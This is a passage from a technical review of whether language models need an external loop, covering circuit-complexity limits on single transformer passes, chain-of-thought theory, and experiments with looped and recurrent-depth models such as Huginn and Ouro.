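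*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of internal division. The researchers used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. In six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, they identified the 0.1 per cent of neurons that they estimated mattered most for each task. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0 per cent. When the researchers disrupted the neurons for one task and tested the model on another, accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent if the tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 per cent if they were not. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the neurons for language were separate from the rest, but those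 for the different kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other.

This weakens the inference from separate networks in the brain to separate modules around a language model, since training alone produced a comparable division of labour. It doesn't count against the component hypothesis, though, because the modules that emerged handle subject matter. None of the 46 tasks was chosen to reveal a monitor, a controller or a lasting memory, which are the parts that CoALA and Clarion add.

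Others doubt that language models are fundamentally like people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald (2026) that because models learn to predict human language, it is hard to know whether their humanlike behaviour reflects shared principles or imitation. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, find that mainstream models are becoming less useful for studying how people predict words. Sripada examined pathways as well as outputs in his experiment, which partly addresses Russin's concern.

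Whether a language model's mechanisms resemble human ones matters less for deciding whether the model is a separate component than for deciding how far the analogy with human cognition holds. A network with an internal monitor that works nothing like a human's would still not need an external one. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's strategy merely because it differs from the one people use.

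### Where the rivals agree with the hypothesis

Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks a single pass is enough. Brown recalls telling his future colleague Ilya Sutskever in 2021 that models which answered instantly would hit economic limits before they reached superintelligence. So Brown accepts the weak form of dependence, at least in practice. He also accepts description but denies separateness. He advises developers to use scaffolds where they help now, but not to spend six months building one.

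Deflationists can readily accept description and weak dependence, because they think a loop supplies serial computation. They reject strong dependence, the claim that a task needs reflection. It matters little to them whether the loop runs inside or outside the model.

Sripada counts the chain of thought as part of a model's slow thinking, so he too relies on the generation loop. He rejects separateness but accepts a version of analogy that divides intuitive from deliberate thought at a different point. The crayon experiment tests a single next word, so both the habit and the rule that overrides it operate within one pass. If overriding a habit is a sign of deliberate thought, a single pass is not purely intuitive.

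### Five questions for the evidence

The views disagree about what a model can do in a single pass. The dependence view predicts that some tasks will always require a loop, however large the model, while sceptics expect larger models to keep doing more without one. Brown proposed tic-tac-toe as a test in 2025. GPT-4.5 played decently without deliberating but made mistakes, and he thought that GPT-6, then unreleased, might play perfectly. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) also points towards the sceptics' view, reporting that written reasoning lengthens and then contracts as a model masters its tasks. However, tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, which a large network could memorise, so tasks that can grow without limit are a better test.

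One question is whether the loop can sit inside the network. Engineers can train a model to deliberate in its chain of thought, or build a recurrent-depth transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Absorption predicts that such models will match an outside controller given equal computation, and separateness predicts that they won't. The evidence can be interpreted in different ways. Apple researchers found that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain complexity, and inferred a limit of chain-of-thought reasoning. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, attributed the collapse to artefacts of the experiment and called it an "agentic gap".

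The rival views disagree about whether the loop is metacognitive or only adds computation. A useful experiment would hold the amount of computation fixed and interfere with the model's assessments, for example by replacing its verdict on its own answer with a random one. Deflationists predict that the gain from the loop will survive. If the loop is metacognitive, the gain should shrink, because the model will keep bad answers and throw away good ones.

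The fourth question is whether the human division between unconscious and conscious processing maps onto models. If a single pass is like unconscious processing and a loop is like conscious processing, people without awareness and models without loops should fail at much the same tasks. Advocates of internal organisation expect to find both sorts of processing within one pass. Anthropic's J-space, a set of internal representations that a model is poised to put into words, is a candidate for the conscious sort. On a smaller scale, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes how one network can use either an intuitive or an analytic route to infer that A outranks C from the facts that A outranks B and B outranks C. The human division is also disputed, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts that the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber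 deny that intuition and reasoning are two kinds of mechanism. If they are right, a neat match between passes and loops in models and two systems in humans would be suspicious.

The last question is whether gains from scaffolds will persist as models improve. Absorption predicts that the gap between a bare model and the same model in a scaffold will shrink with each generation, as Cherny says it does. The component hypothesis predicts a lasting gap, at least for functions that training does not supply, such as a record of last month's work. Everyday experience is a poor guide because developers rewrite their scaffolds for each new model and then give it harder tasks. A fair comparison would run old and new models on the same tasks, with and without the same scaffold. It would also remove the scaffold's parts one at a time, since a planning prompt might become useless while a test suite becomes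 indispensable.

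## What a single pass through a transformer can and cannot compute

A shell game is a better test than tic-tac-toe of what a model can do in a single pass. Five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and a player swaps two of them at a time. The list of swaps can be as long as anyone likes, so no model can have memorised every list. Someone following a game of eight swaps would update the row like this:

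| Swap | Places exchanged | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | ABCDE |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | DCABE |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | DCEBA |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | DBECA |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | ABECD |
| 7 | 3 and 4 | ABCED |
| 8 | 2 and 5 | ADCEB |

These eight steps have to happen in order, since each swap acts on the row the previous one left. The player needs only seven bits of memory to record the current order, because five cups have 120 possible orders. For this reason, *Budget-Constrained Embodied Perception* (2026) treats rounds of computation, not memory, as the scarce resource in tasks like this.

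Within a single pass through a transformer, no layer sends anything back to an earlier one. The longest chain of steps in which each depends on the last is therefore limited to about the number of layers, however many positions the network processes in parallel.

A network can still do better than one swap per layer if it works out the combined effect of neighbouring swaps before it knows where the cups are. Each combined effect can be written as the order it would produce from 12345. Exchanging places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives 23145, which means that the first place receives the cup that was second, the second place the cup that was third, and the third place the cup that was first. The four pairs do not depend on one another, so the network can combine all of them at once. It then merges the four results into two, and the two into one:

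| Round | Combined effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23145, 42513, 54321, 15432 |
| 2 | 43521, 51234 |
| 3 | 14352 |

Applying the last entry to ABCDE gives ADCEB, the same row as before. Pairing took three rounds instead of eight steps. Sixteen swaps would need four rounds, a thousand ten, and a million twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers is fixed. A network with only enough layers for three rounds can handle eight swaps but not nine, unless there is a quicker method than pairing.

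### Circuits of fixed depth

For some tasks there is a quicker method. If every swap exchanged the same two cups, only one fact about the list would matter, namely whether the number of swaps was odd. Computer scientists call this problem parity: given a row of 0s and 1s, is the number of 1s odd? A threshold gate, which reports whether at least $k$ of its inputs are 1, makes parity easy. One row of gates can test the same input for at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on, all at the same time. Alternately adding and subtracting the results gives the answer:

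$$\text{parity} = [\ge 1] - [\ge 2] + [\ge 3] - [\ge 4] + \dots$$

If the input has five 1s, the first five tests give 1 and the rest give 0, so the sum is 1. A longer input needs more gates but not more rows of gates.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their depth is the same for inputs of every length and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. Parity is in TC0. NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the length, as the number of rounds does in the cup game. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. There is a fixed-depth shortcut for four cups or fewer, though it is more elaborate than counting, but nobody knows one for five. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts Barrington's 1989 proof that tracking five objects is complete for NC1, which means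 that a fixed-depth threshold circuit for the cups would give such a circuit for every other problem in NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that log-precision transformers can solve only problems in TC0. Log precision means that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Ten bits are enough to point to any one of a thousand tokens, but far too few to store them all. At this precision, threshold circuits of constant depth can carry out the arithmetic in each layer, and the number of layers is also constant, so the whole circuit has constant depth. The bound does not depend much on the choice of precision, since *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends it to levels far beyond anything practical.

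So the cup game with a growing list is beyond a single pass only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Most specialists expect that they are, but no one has proved it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a September paper on when a transformer can do without its chain of thought, called this its "sole unproved assumption". *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) still assumed it in November. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems that its author checked on 10 August 2026, describes how a proof might go. Researchers already know that a threshold circuit of depth $d$ needs at least $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires to compute parity, with $c$ about 2.41. Proving a bound of the same form for a problem like the five cups, for every $c$ above 1, would show that the classes differ.

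AI systems have settled several famous questions in this field in recent months, so older claims that a problem is open need checking. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (24 November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed Anthropic's proof of an algebraic relative of the P versus NP conjecture. He called it the year's most important result in complexity theory so far, but said it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), he described how OpenAI refuted a different assumption that many hardness results relied on. That refutation does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1, but it is a good reason not to treat a long-standing conjecture as fact.

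If the classes turned out to be equal, the argument about cups would fail, but some other limits might still hold. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a log-precision transformer cannot solve large systems of linear equations if TC0 differs from P, which is a weaker assumption. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

### What written steps and extra layers add

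The generation loop gets around this limit by feeding the output of each pass back into the first layer. A model playing the shell game can write out the new order after each swap (BACDE, then BCADE, and so on). Each pass then only has to find the latest order and the next swap and combine them, which takes the same few layers however many swaps the list has.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of written steps. Let $t(n)$ be the number of steps that a model may write for an input of length $n$, and $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ the problems it can then solve. They prove that

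$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n).$$

On the left are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps. On the right are those that it can solve with about $t(n)+\log n$ cells of memory. The consequences for chains of different lengths are:

| Written steps | What they make possible |
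|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC0 only |
| About $\log n$ | Little more; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that these steps would help with |
| Proportional to $n$ | Tracking anything with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

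For the cups, the model therefore has to write notes in proportion to the length of the list. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist, assuming an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design, but leave open whether training would produce them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that writing $T$ steps raises the number of serial steps a transformer can perform from a constant to $T$. It also reports experiments on three tasks thought to be inherently serial, in which transformers without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed altogether.

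Adding layers also provides more serial steps, and the task needs far fewer of them than with a chain of thought. According to a 2025 proof by Merrill and Sabharwal, a depth that grows with $\log n$ is necessary and sufficient for tracking a system with a fixed number of states through $n$ updates. For 1,024 swaps, a chain of thought writes 1,024 rows, whereas combining the swaps in pairs takes ten rounds. A recurrent-depth transformer can get the extra depth by repeating its layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that repeating layers is strictly more powerful than writing steps when both methods get only logarithmically many repetitions.

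The same arithmetic makes the limit on ordinary transformers look less severe. If one round of pairing takes four layers, a 12-layer network has room for three rounds, enough for eight swaps. A 96-layer network has room for 24 rounds, enough for more than 16 million swaps, which is more than anybody is likely to put in a prompt. So although the theorem rules out a single network that works for lists of every length, a large network could still work for every list it is given in practice.

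### State that climbs the stack

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that the design causes problems well before a list gets that long. They are concerned with state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of a changing situation. If $s_t$ is the record after input $x_t$, then

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t).$$

A network that updates its record one input at a time must compute $s_{t-1}$ in some layer before it can compute $s_t$ in a higher one. Each update therefore needs at least one more layer, so the number of layers limits how many updates the network can make in a single pass.

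Even when a model has layers to spare, its lower layers cannot use what the higher ones compute, including at later words. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash advised him against sandals because he would be on a river bank, then said he was very likely to find a cash machine there. Earlier experiments by Lepori and colleagues on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, suggest a cause. At the word "bank", the lower layers represented a mixture of both meanings, and only the higher layers resolved it to the river bank. The lower layers had no access to that result at later words, so the model could rely on the association between banks and cash machines. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often.

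They argue that repeating the layers does not fully solve the problem. A recurrent-depth transformer still processes all positions in parallel on each repetition, so the record after the fifth swap has to sit higher in the unrolled stack than the record after the fourth. A fixed number of repetitions can therefore track only a limited number of swaps. To track an arbitrary state indefinitely, a network needs a path from a high layer at one token to a low layer at a later one. Training must then process the text in order, which gives up the parallelism that made transformers practical to train at great scale. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that this might be a general tradeoff for any architecture as easy to parallelise.

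A chain of thought also provides such a path, but Mozer and colleagues call it "a cop out" for everyday inferences. They think a model should not need to keep reminding itself how two characters in a novel are related, because people do not need to. They want networks with internal recurrence to make these inferences instead. Their argument supports the claim that some tasks need a loop, but it also gives a reason to put the loop inside the network.

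Assuming one layer per update is too pessimistic for many tasks, as they accept. Tracking the cups doesn't require a layer for each swap, because any number of swaps combines into one of 120 rearrangements. A long computer program usually has no such shortcut, since its combined effect on every possible memory state may be too complicated to write down. Transformers can also look up some information instead of tracking it. If a story mentions a character's name once, attention can retrieve it hundreds of pages later without any layer having kept it up to date. The argument is strongest for long series of updates that the network can neither combine nor replace with a lookup.

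### What models do without writing anything down

Trained models do carry out several dependent steps in one pass. To complete "The author of *Emma* was born in the village of", a model has to identify Jane Austen and then recall that she was born in Steventon. In 2024 Biran and colleagues found that models complete the first step of such questions in their lower layers and the second in higher ones. The researchers corrected some wrong answers by copying a vector from a high layer back into a lower one and running the rest of the network again. This fits Mozer and colleagues' account, because in those cases the model had found the intermediate fact too late, with too few layers left to use it.

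Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, built that repair into the network by adding connections from the high layers at each token to the low layers at the next, so that the longest path of computation grows with the length of the text. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, on parity for rows of up to 70 digits. The ordinary version reached 53.78 per cent accuracy, little better than guessing, while the version with the extra connections reached 100 per cent. The connections added very little computation, so the improvement in this case came from a longer chain of dependent steps rather than from more total computation.

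Tang and Lu cite the TC0 bound as background, but parity is inside TC0. Even combining the digits in pairs would take only seven rounds for 70 digits. No theorem prevented the ordinary model from solving the task, but fine-tuning did not find a solution. Failing a task in a single pass is therefore poor evidence that a single pass cannot do it, because a model may have enough layers and still never learn to use them.

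The shortfall can be large in arithmetic. *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* reports tests of models on arithmetic problems with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 50% accuracy on problems with about 5.2 operations, GPT-5.2 on those with about 3.8, and GPT-4.1 on those with about 3.1. Developers do not publish the number of layers in these models, but each almost certainly has many times five.

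Researchers can use filler tokens, meaningless text placed before an answer, to separate extra computation from written reasoning. Filler tokens give the network more positions in every layer, but they carry no partial results and add no layers. Even with a great many of them, a transformer remains inside TC0. Transformers trained specifically to use filler tokens reached perfect accuracy on certain tasks where the same kind of model did badly if it had to answer immediately, but ordinary language models of the time gained nothing from them.

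More recent models do benefit from filler tokens. In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that counting "1 2 3" and so on before the answer raised Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45 to 51 per cent. Later runs with differently framed instructions gave almost the same result, which suggests that the model was not simply taking the filler as a hint to try harder. So a deflationist can point to a real benefit from parallel computation alone. The benefit is modest, though, and filler cannot supply a long sequence of serial steps.

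Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the broadest measurements. It defines a model's time horizon as the time humans need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time without a chain of thought. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, has a horizon of about three minutes. Without a chain of thought, it can answer questions for which the older reasoning model o3-mini would write about 1,500 tokens. Across models, the horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If that trend continues, the horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

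This growth is good evidence against treating any particular task as permanently out of reach of a single pass, since a later model may need no written reasoning where an earlier one needed a page. It is weaker evidence that the need for loops will disappear. The benchmarks mix knowledge, pattern recognition and serial work, so a model can improve on them without getting better at long chains of dependent steps. A task that takes a person three minutes may also include a lot of work that a network can do in parallel, such as searching memory for a useful fact. A direct test would be to give successive models longer and longer lists of swaps and check whether the length they can handle in one pass keeps growing.

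### From the theorems to dependence

The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a practical transformer may easily solve the same problems when the inputs are short. The theorems also mostly concern perfect solutions, so a model that tracks the cups correctly on nearly every list but fails on a few does not contradict the basic bound. *Ceiling of a Task* extends the limit to average performance on a close relative of the cup game, but only by assuming that fixed-depth circuits fail at almost every input length, which is a stronger condition than failing at some length.

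With those qualifications, the results support the weak form of dependence. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through lists of every length in a single pass, regardless of layer size or training. Larger models can handle longer lists before they fail. A fixed-depth transformer that writes down each row can track the cups through lists of every length.

The theorems do not support the strong form, in which a task needs reflection. The chain of thought for the cups consists of rows of letters, and the model never has to judge whether a row is right. A mistake in one row would carry over to the next, but the idealised model in the theorems never makes one. A real model does, and checking each row might well improve its accuracy, but that is a claim about errors and needs a separate test.

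The results do not favour the view that a language model is one component of a larger architecture either. Written steps, a stack that grows with the input, or connections from high layers to low ones can each supply the missing serial steps. Written steps need only the generation loop, which counts here as part of the model, and the other two are changes to the network itself. An outside controller could also pass the row of cups from one call to the next, but the mathematical results do not require one.

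Writing the state down is not always enough either. When Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to choose a number for a guessing game, it chose 42 in its written reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. The next guess was 42, and it answered "lower" again, although its choice was still in its input. The right answer required only a comparison of two identical numbers, not a long chain of steps.

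## Building the loop into the network

A recurrent-depth transformer, also called a looped transformer, runs its layers repeatedly before it produces each token. This lets a network with few layers carry out as long a chain of dependent steps as a deeper one, without generating intermediate tokens. The idea dates from 2018, but researchers have only recently trained such networks as language models with billions of parameters. These models are directly relevant to the claim that the loop is separate from the language model, because the looped layers are part of the trained model.

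### Opening layers, a loop and closing layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It computes the probabilities for each next token in five steps:

1. Two opening layers turn the input tokens into vectors, $e$.
2. The model fills a second set of vectors, the state $s_0$, with random numbers.
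3. A block of four layers, $R$, combines $e$ with $s_0$ and outputs a new state, $s_1$.
4. The same block combines $e$ with $s_1$ to give $s_2$, and so on, typically for 32 loops.
5. Two closing layers turn the last state into probabilities.

Each loop therefore computes $s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$. The block receives $e$ every time because otherwise the final state would depend only on where the loop started. The random start pushes training towards a block that reaches the same final state from any starting point.

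For a network with $p$ opening layers, $k$ layers looped $d$ times and $l$ closing layers, Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, give the effective depth as

$$p + kd + l .$$

With 32 loops, Huginn runs $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers of computation from only eight layers of weights. At four layers per round of pairing, those loops would be enough for about four billion swaps in the shell game, if the model learned to use them.

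In an early attempt to train Huginn, the model learned to ignore the state passed from one loop to the next, so it predicted text equally well after one loop and after 32. Geiping and colleagues changed the normalisation steps, which keep the vectors at a stable scale, and lowered the learning rate. The final run used about 800 billion tokens and a randomly chosen number of loops at each training step, averaging 32.

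The finished Huginn model depends heavily on its loops. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, it answered 42 per cent correctly after 32 loops and none correctly after one loop. Its prompt included eight worked examples and it could write out its steps, so written reasoning did not make up for the missing loops. Geiping and colleagues also trained a comparison model with the same eight layers but no looping. After 180 billion tokens of training, it scored 2.2 per cent on GSM8K, while Huginn scored 10.2 per cent. Both were trained on the same data, but Huginn used far more computation, so this comparison cannot show that looping is a better use of computation than adding layers.

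### Ouro and the difference between storing and combining facts

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger training effort, which used 7.7 trillion tokens to produce the Ouro models. These have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and repeat their whole stack of layers four times. The smaller model scored 82.4 per cent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model almost three times its size, scored 59.6. Qwen did better on MMLU, a test that depends more on factual knowledge, scoring 73.2 per cent to Ouro's 67.4.

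Two small experiments help explain this pattern. In the first, Zhu and colleagues trained networks to memorise invented biographies and estimated that they stored about two bits per parameter, with or without loops. In the second, networks had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with no written steps. On expressions of length 24, a three-layer network looped four times was right 92.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary 12-layer network, which does the same amount of computation. Looping seems to help a network combine information without increasing how much it can store. Huginn's results fit this explanation, since giving it a relevant fact raised its score on a science quiz from 38.2 to 49.2 per cent.

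### Passing vectors from one token to the next

Huginn and Ouro loop within the computation of a single token. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", loops from each position in the text to the next. It feeds the final layer's output vector back in as the next input, without first converting it to a token.

A vector can hold more than a word can. If a model is looking for a route through one-way streets and comes to a fork, a vector can represent both branches at once, whereas a written chain of thought has to name one and perhaps return to the other later. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Coconut carries several possible next steps in this way. Coconut outperformed written chains of thought on some logical tasks that need a lot of search, and struck a better balance between accuracy and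 efficiency.

Coconut also has a path from high layers back to low layers at later steps, which Mozer and colleagues thought models needed to track a changing situation. Huginn can have one too, if each token's state starts from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers. Geiping and colleagues found that this change reduced the number of loops Huginn needed by one or two on average, without any further training.

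### A hierarchy that hardly mattered

The most elaborate loop came from a design modelled on the brain. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network with only 27 million parameters, divided between a low-level module that updates often and a high-level module that updates less often. The network solves Sudoku, finds the shortest path through 30 by 30 mazes, and attempts ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It is not a language model, but it tests whether a loop needs specialised parts.

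ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI competition, tested this by removing or replacing parts of the model. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) reports that the model solved 32 per cent of the puzzles in the first version of the benchmark and 2 per cent in the harder second version. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as the two modules. An outer loop, which received little attention in the original paper, mattered much more. It sends the model's result back through the network up to 16 times to refine it, and during training the model receives a correction after every round. Most of the improvement came from using this loop in training.

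Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design further with the Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises a draft answer. It scored 45 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8 per cent on the second, better than the much more complicated model. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that several recurrent designs removed errors steadily over 16 rounds, while a plain transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong cells per puzzle.

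This counts against the view that the layout of a mind matters, and fits the reading of Sutton's lesson that favours a plain cycle of revision over an elaborate arrangement of modules. But the puzzle scores are weaker evidence than they look, because ARC Prize found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mostly memorised solutions to the tasks in the evaluation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that a vote over 1,000 samples added 10.75 percentage points to the smaller model's score, and that accuracy fell to zero when the model received a blank or random label in place of the puzzle's own. The loop was refining answers to puzzles that the network had learned to recognise by their labels, which is a much narrower skill than working out an unfamiliar rule.

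### Equal depth and equal computation

Comparing looped and ordinary models with equal numbers of parameters favors the looped ones. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that running a model $N$ times in training multiplies the computation by about $N$. They argue that a fair comparison for the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro is an ordinary model with about 10.4 billion parameters. The closest in size that Zhu and colleagues tested is Gemma3-12B. Ouro beat it on MATH500 (90.9 to 83.2) and narrowly on MMLU (74.6 to 72.1), but lost on the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions (66.4 to 72.4). This is a respectable result for Ouro, but the two models were trained on different data, so the differences in score may not come from the loops.

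Gao and colleagues multiply all 3.5 billion of Huginn's parameters by 32 loops and propose comparing it with a 112-billion-parameter model. That comparison seems too harsh, because only 1.5 billion of the parameters are in the loop. Geiping and colleagues estimate that a 32-loop run takes about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. Even so, OLMo-2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model with better training data, scored far higher than Huginn on GSM8K.

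Controlled experiments on looping layers have had mixed results. In *LoopFormer*, Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026) compared a network of 24 different layers with one of three layers looped eight times, using the same text and the same amount of computation. The ordinary network predicted text better. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was 9.49, compared with 10.91 for the looped network. Perplexity fell to 10.28 in a looped version whose layers also received their progress through the loop as an input. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) measured how fast accuracy rises with the logarithm of depth. On simple reasoning tasks, accuracy rose 1.19 times as fast when the added depth came from looping as when it came from new layers.

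Looping helps most clearly when a network must apply one fact after another, as in the question about Jane Austen's birthplace. An ordinary network may store the second fact only in its lower layers, which have already run by the time the higher layers identify the author. A looped network can reach that fact on its next loop. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented facts, some of which never appeared in a two-step question during training. A four-layer network looped twice eventually learned to combine those facts too, but an ordinary eight-layer network, which does the same amount of computation, never did, however long it trained.

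A similar experiment shows that comparisons between looped and ordinary networks can mislead. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained networks to follow up to 15 arrows around a shuffled cycle of 16 nodes. A network with four layers looped eight times solved the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary network with 32 different layers solved it in none. But with a lower learning rate, the ordinary network succeeded in four of five runs. So at equal depth the loop made the method easier to learn, but an ordinary network could also represent it. Sesodia and colleagues cite scaling laws by Schwethelm and colleagues that measure how many added layers one extra loop is worth, a number that presumably varies with the task.

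Gao and colleagues regard it as a serious obstacle to looping that, for a fixed training budget, extra parameters can improve a model more than extra loops. They cite Parcae, a looped model by Prairie and colleagues, among the studies of this problem. Their own looped model, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion of them for each token. It substantially outperformed an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters that took equally long to train. Loopie did about 42 per cent more computation per token in that time, because it has fewer layers to hold in memory and the hardware could process larger batches. The result is good evidence that looping can help. However, Loopie's 27 layers run only twice each, which gives an effective depth of 54, only slightly more than the ordinary model's 48, so its advantage can't come from a much longer chain of serial steps.

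There is no public evidence that any leading deployed model uses recurrent depth, though developers disclose too little about their designs to rule it out. Gao and colleagues write that earlier looped models had offered no clear path to a flagship model of about a trillion parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that every extra loop delays the next token and, in standard software, takes up more memory for the vectors that attention reuses from earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues could cut that memory to a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy while Ouro was generating text, but not while it was reading the prompt. They also tried the kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, but it brought no significant gain, partly because fast text-generation software assumes a fixed number of layers.

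### Longer problems and too many loops

If a network has learned one step of a method, running more loops should let it solve longer problems, and up to a point it does. In another experiment by Kohli and colleagues, a network trained with eight loops learned to answer questions that chain together up to 16 invented facts. It failed on longer chains until the researchers let it run more loops, which allowed it to handle up to 24 facts. Networks trained with four loops or fewer did not improve with extra loops.

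*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines how such networks work through similar chains. In one design, the network keeps the current person or object at a fixed position in the text while its attention moves along the list of relations, one per loop. Each relation's vector also contains a kind of marker for whether the loop has already used it. When the researchers gave an unused relation the vector of a used one, the network skipped it, and accuracy at that step fell from 93.8 to 9.4 per cent. Adding the "unused" marker restored accuracy to 93.8 per cent. The state therefore includes information about the network's progress through its own computation, which affects what it does next. On very long chains, the markers deteriorate and the network loses track of where it is. In some tasks, it reaches the right answer by a shortcut, without representing all the intermediate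 results.

More loops can also spoil an answer that was already right, a failure known as overthinking. Ouro trained with four loops, and its scores fall when it runs for longer:

| Loops | 1.4-billion model, MMLU (%) | 2.6-billion reasoning model, OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 76.4 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.3 |

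The reasoning model degrades more, perhaps because it writes a long solution before its answer and a bad token anywhere can lead to a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues found that even within the trained range, further loops do not steadily improve every token. Huginn became confident too early on 10 to 15 per cent of the tokens in its written solutions, then tried to revise its choice. Many of these tokens were numbers and arithmetic signs.

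One cause of overthinking is that small errors can build up in the residual stream over many loops. Kavuncu and Hafez (2026), in *LSTM-UT*, studied this with Rule 30, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that produces chaotic patterns. Each loop had to perform one update, and training covered up to 12. A plain looped network lost the correct pattern after 18 to 31 updates. Kavuncu and Hafez then multiplied the old stream by a fixed $\lambda$ before adding the block's contribution $\Delta(x)$:

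$$x \leftarrow \lambda x + \Delta(x), \qquad \lambda = 0.9 .$$

With this change alone, the network was still right on 99.6 per cent of rows after 60 updates. An error that the block does not alter now shrinks by a tenth per loop, so it halves in about seven loops. Parcae also shrinks what it carries over from one loop to the next. But these remedies may not work for every task. Another standard remedy, feeding the input back in at each loop as Huginn does, did not stop overthinking in Kohli and colleagues' networks.

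### Deciding when to stop

A network that stops at the right moment would avoid overthinking and save computation, and it might also count as monitoring itself. The simplest method is to stop when the state or the output has settled. Huginn can stop once two successive loops give nearly the same probabilities, and Yu and colleagues found that a rule of this kind almost doubled its speed without lowering its GSM8K score. But Kohli and colleagues found that the rule often stopped their networks too early, when the output had stopped changing but was still very uncertain. They got better results by also requiring low uncertainty. In the Rule 30 task, a network that settled would fail, because every loop has to produce a new row.

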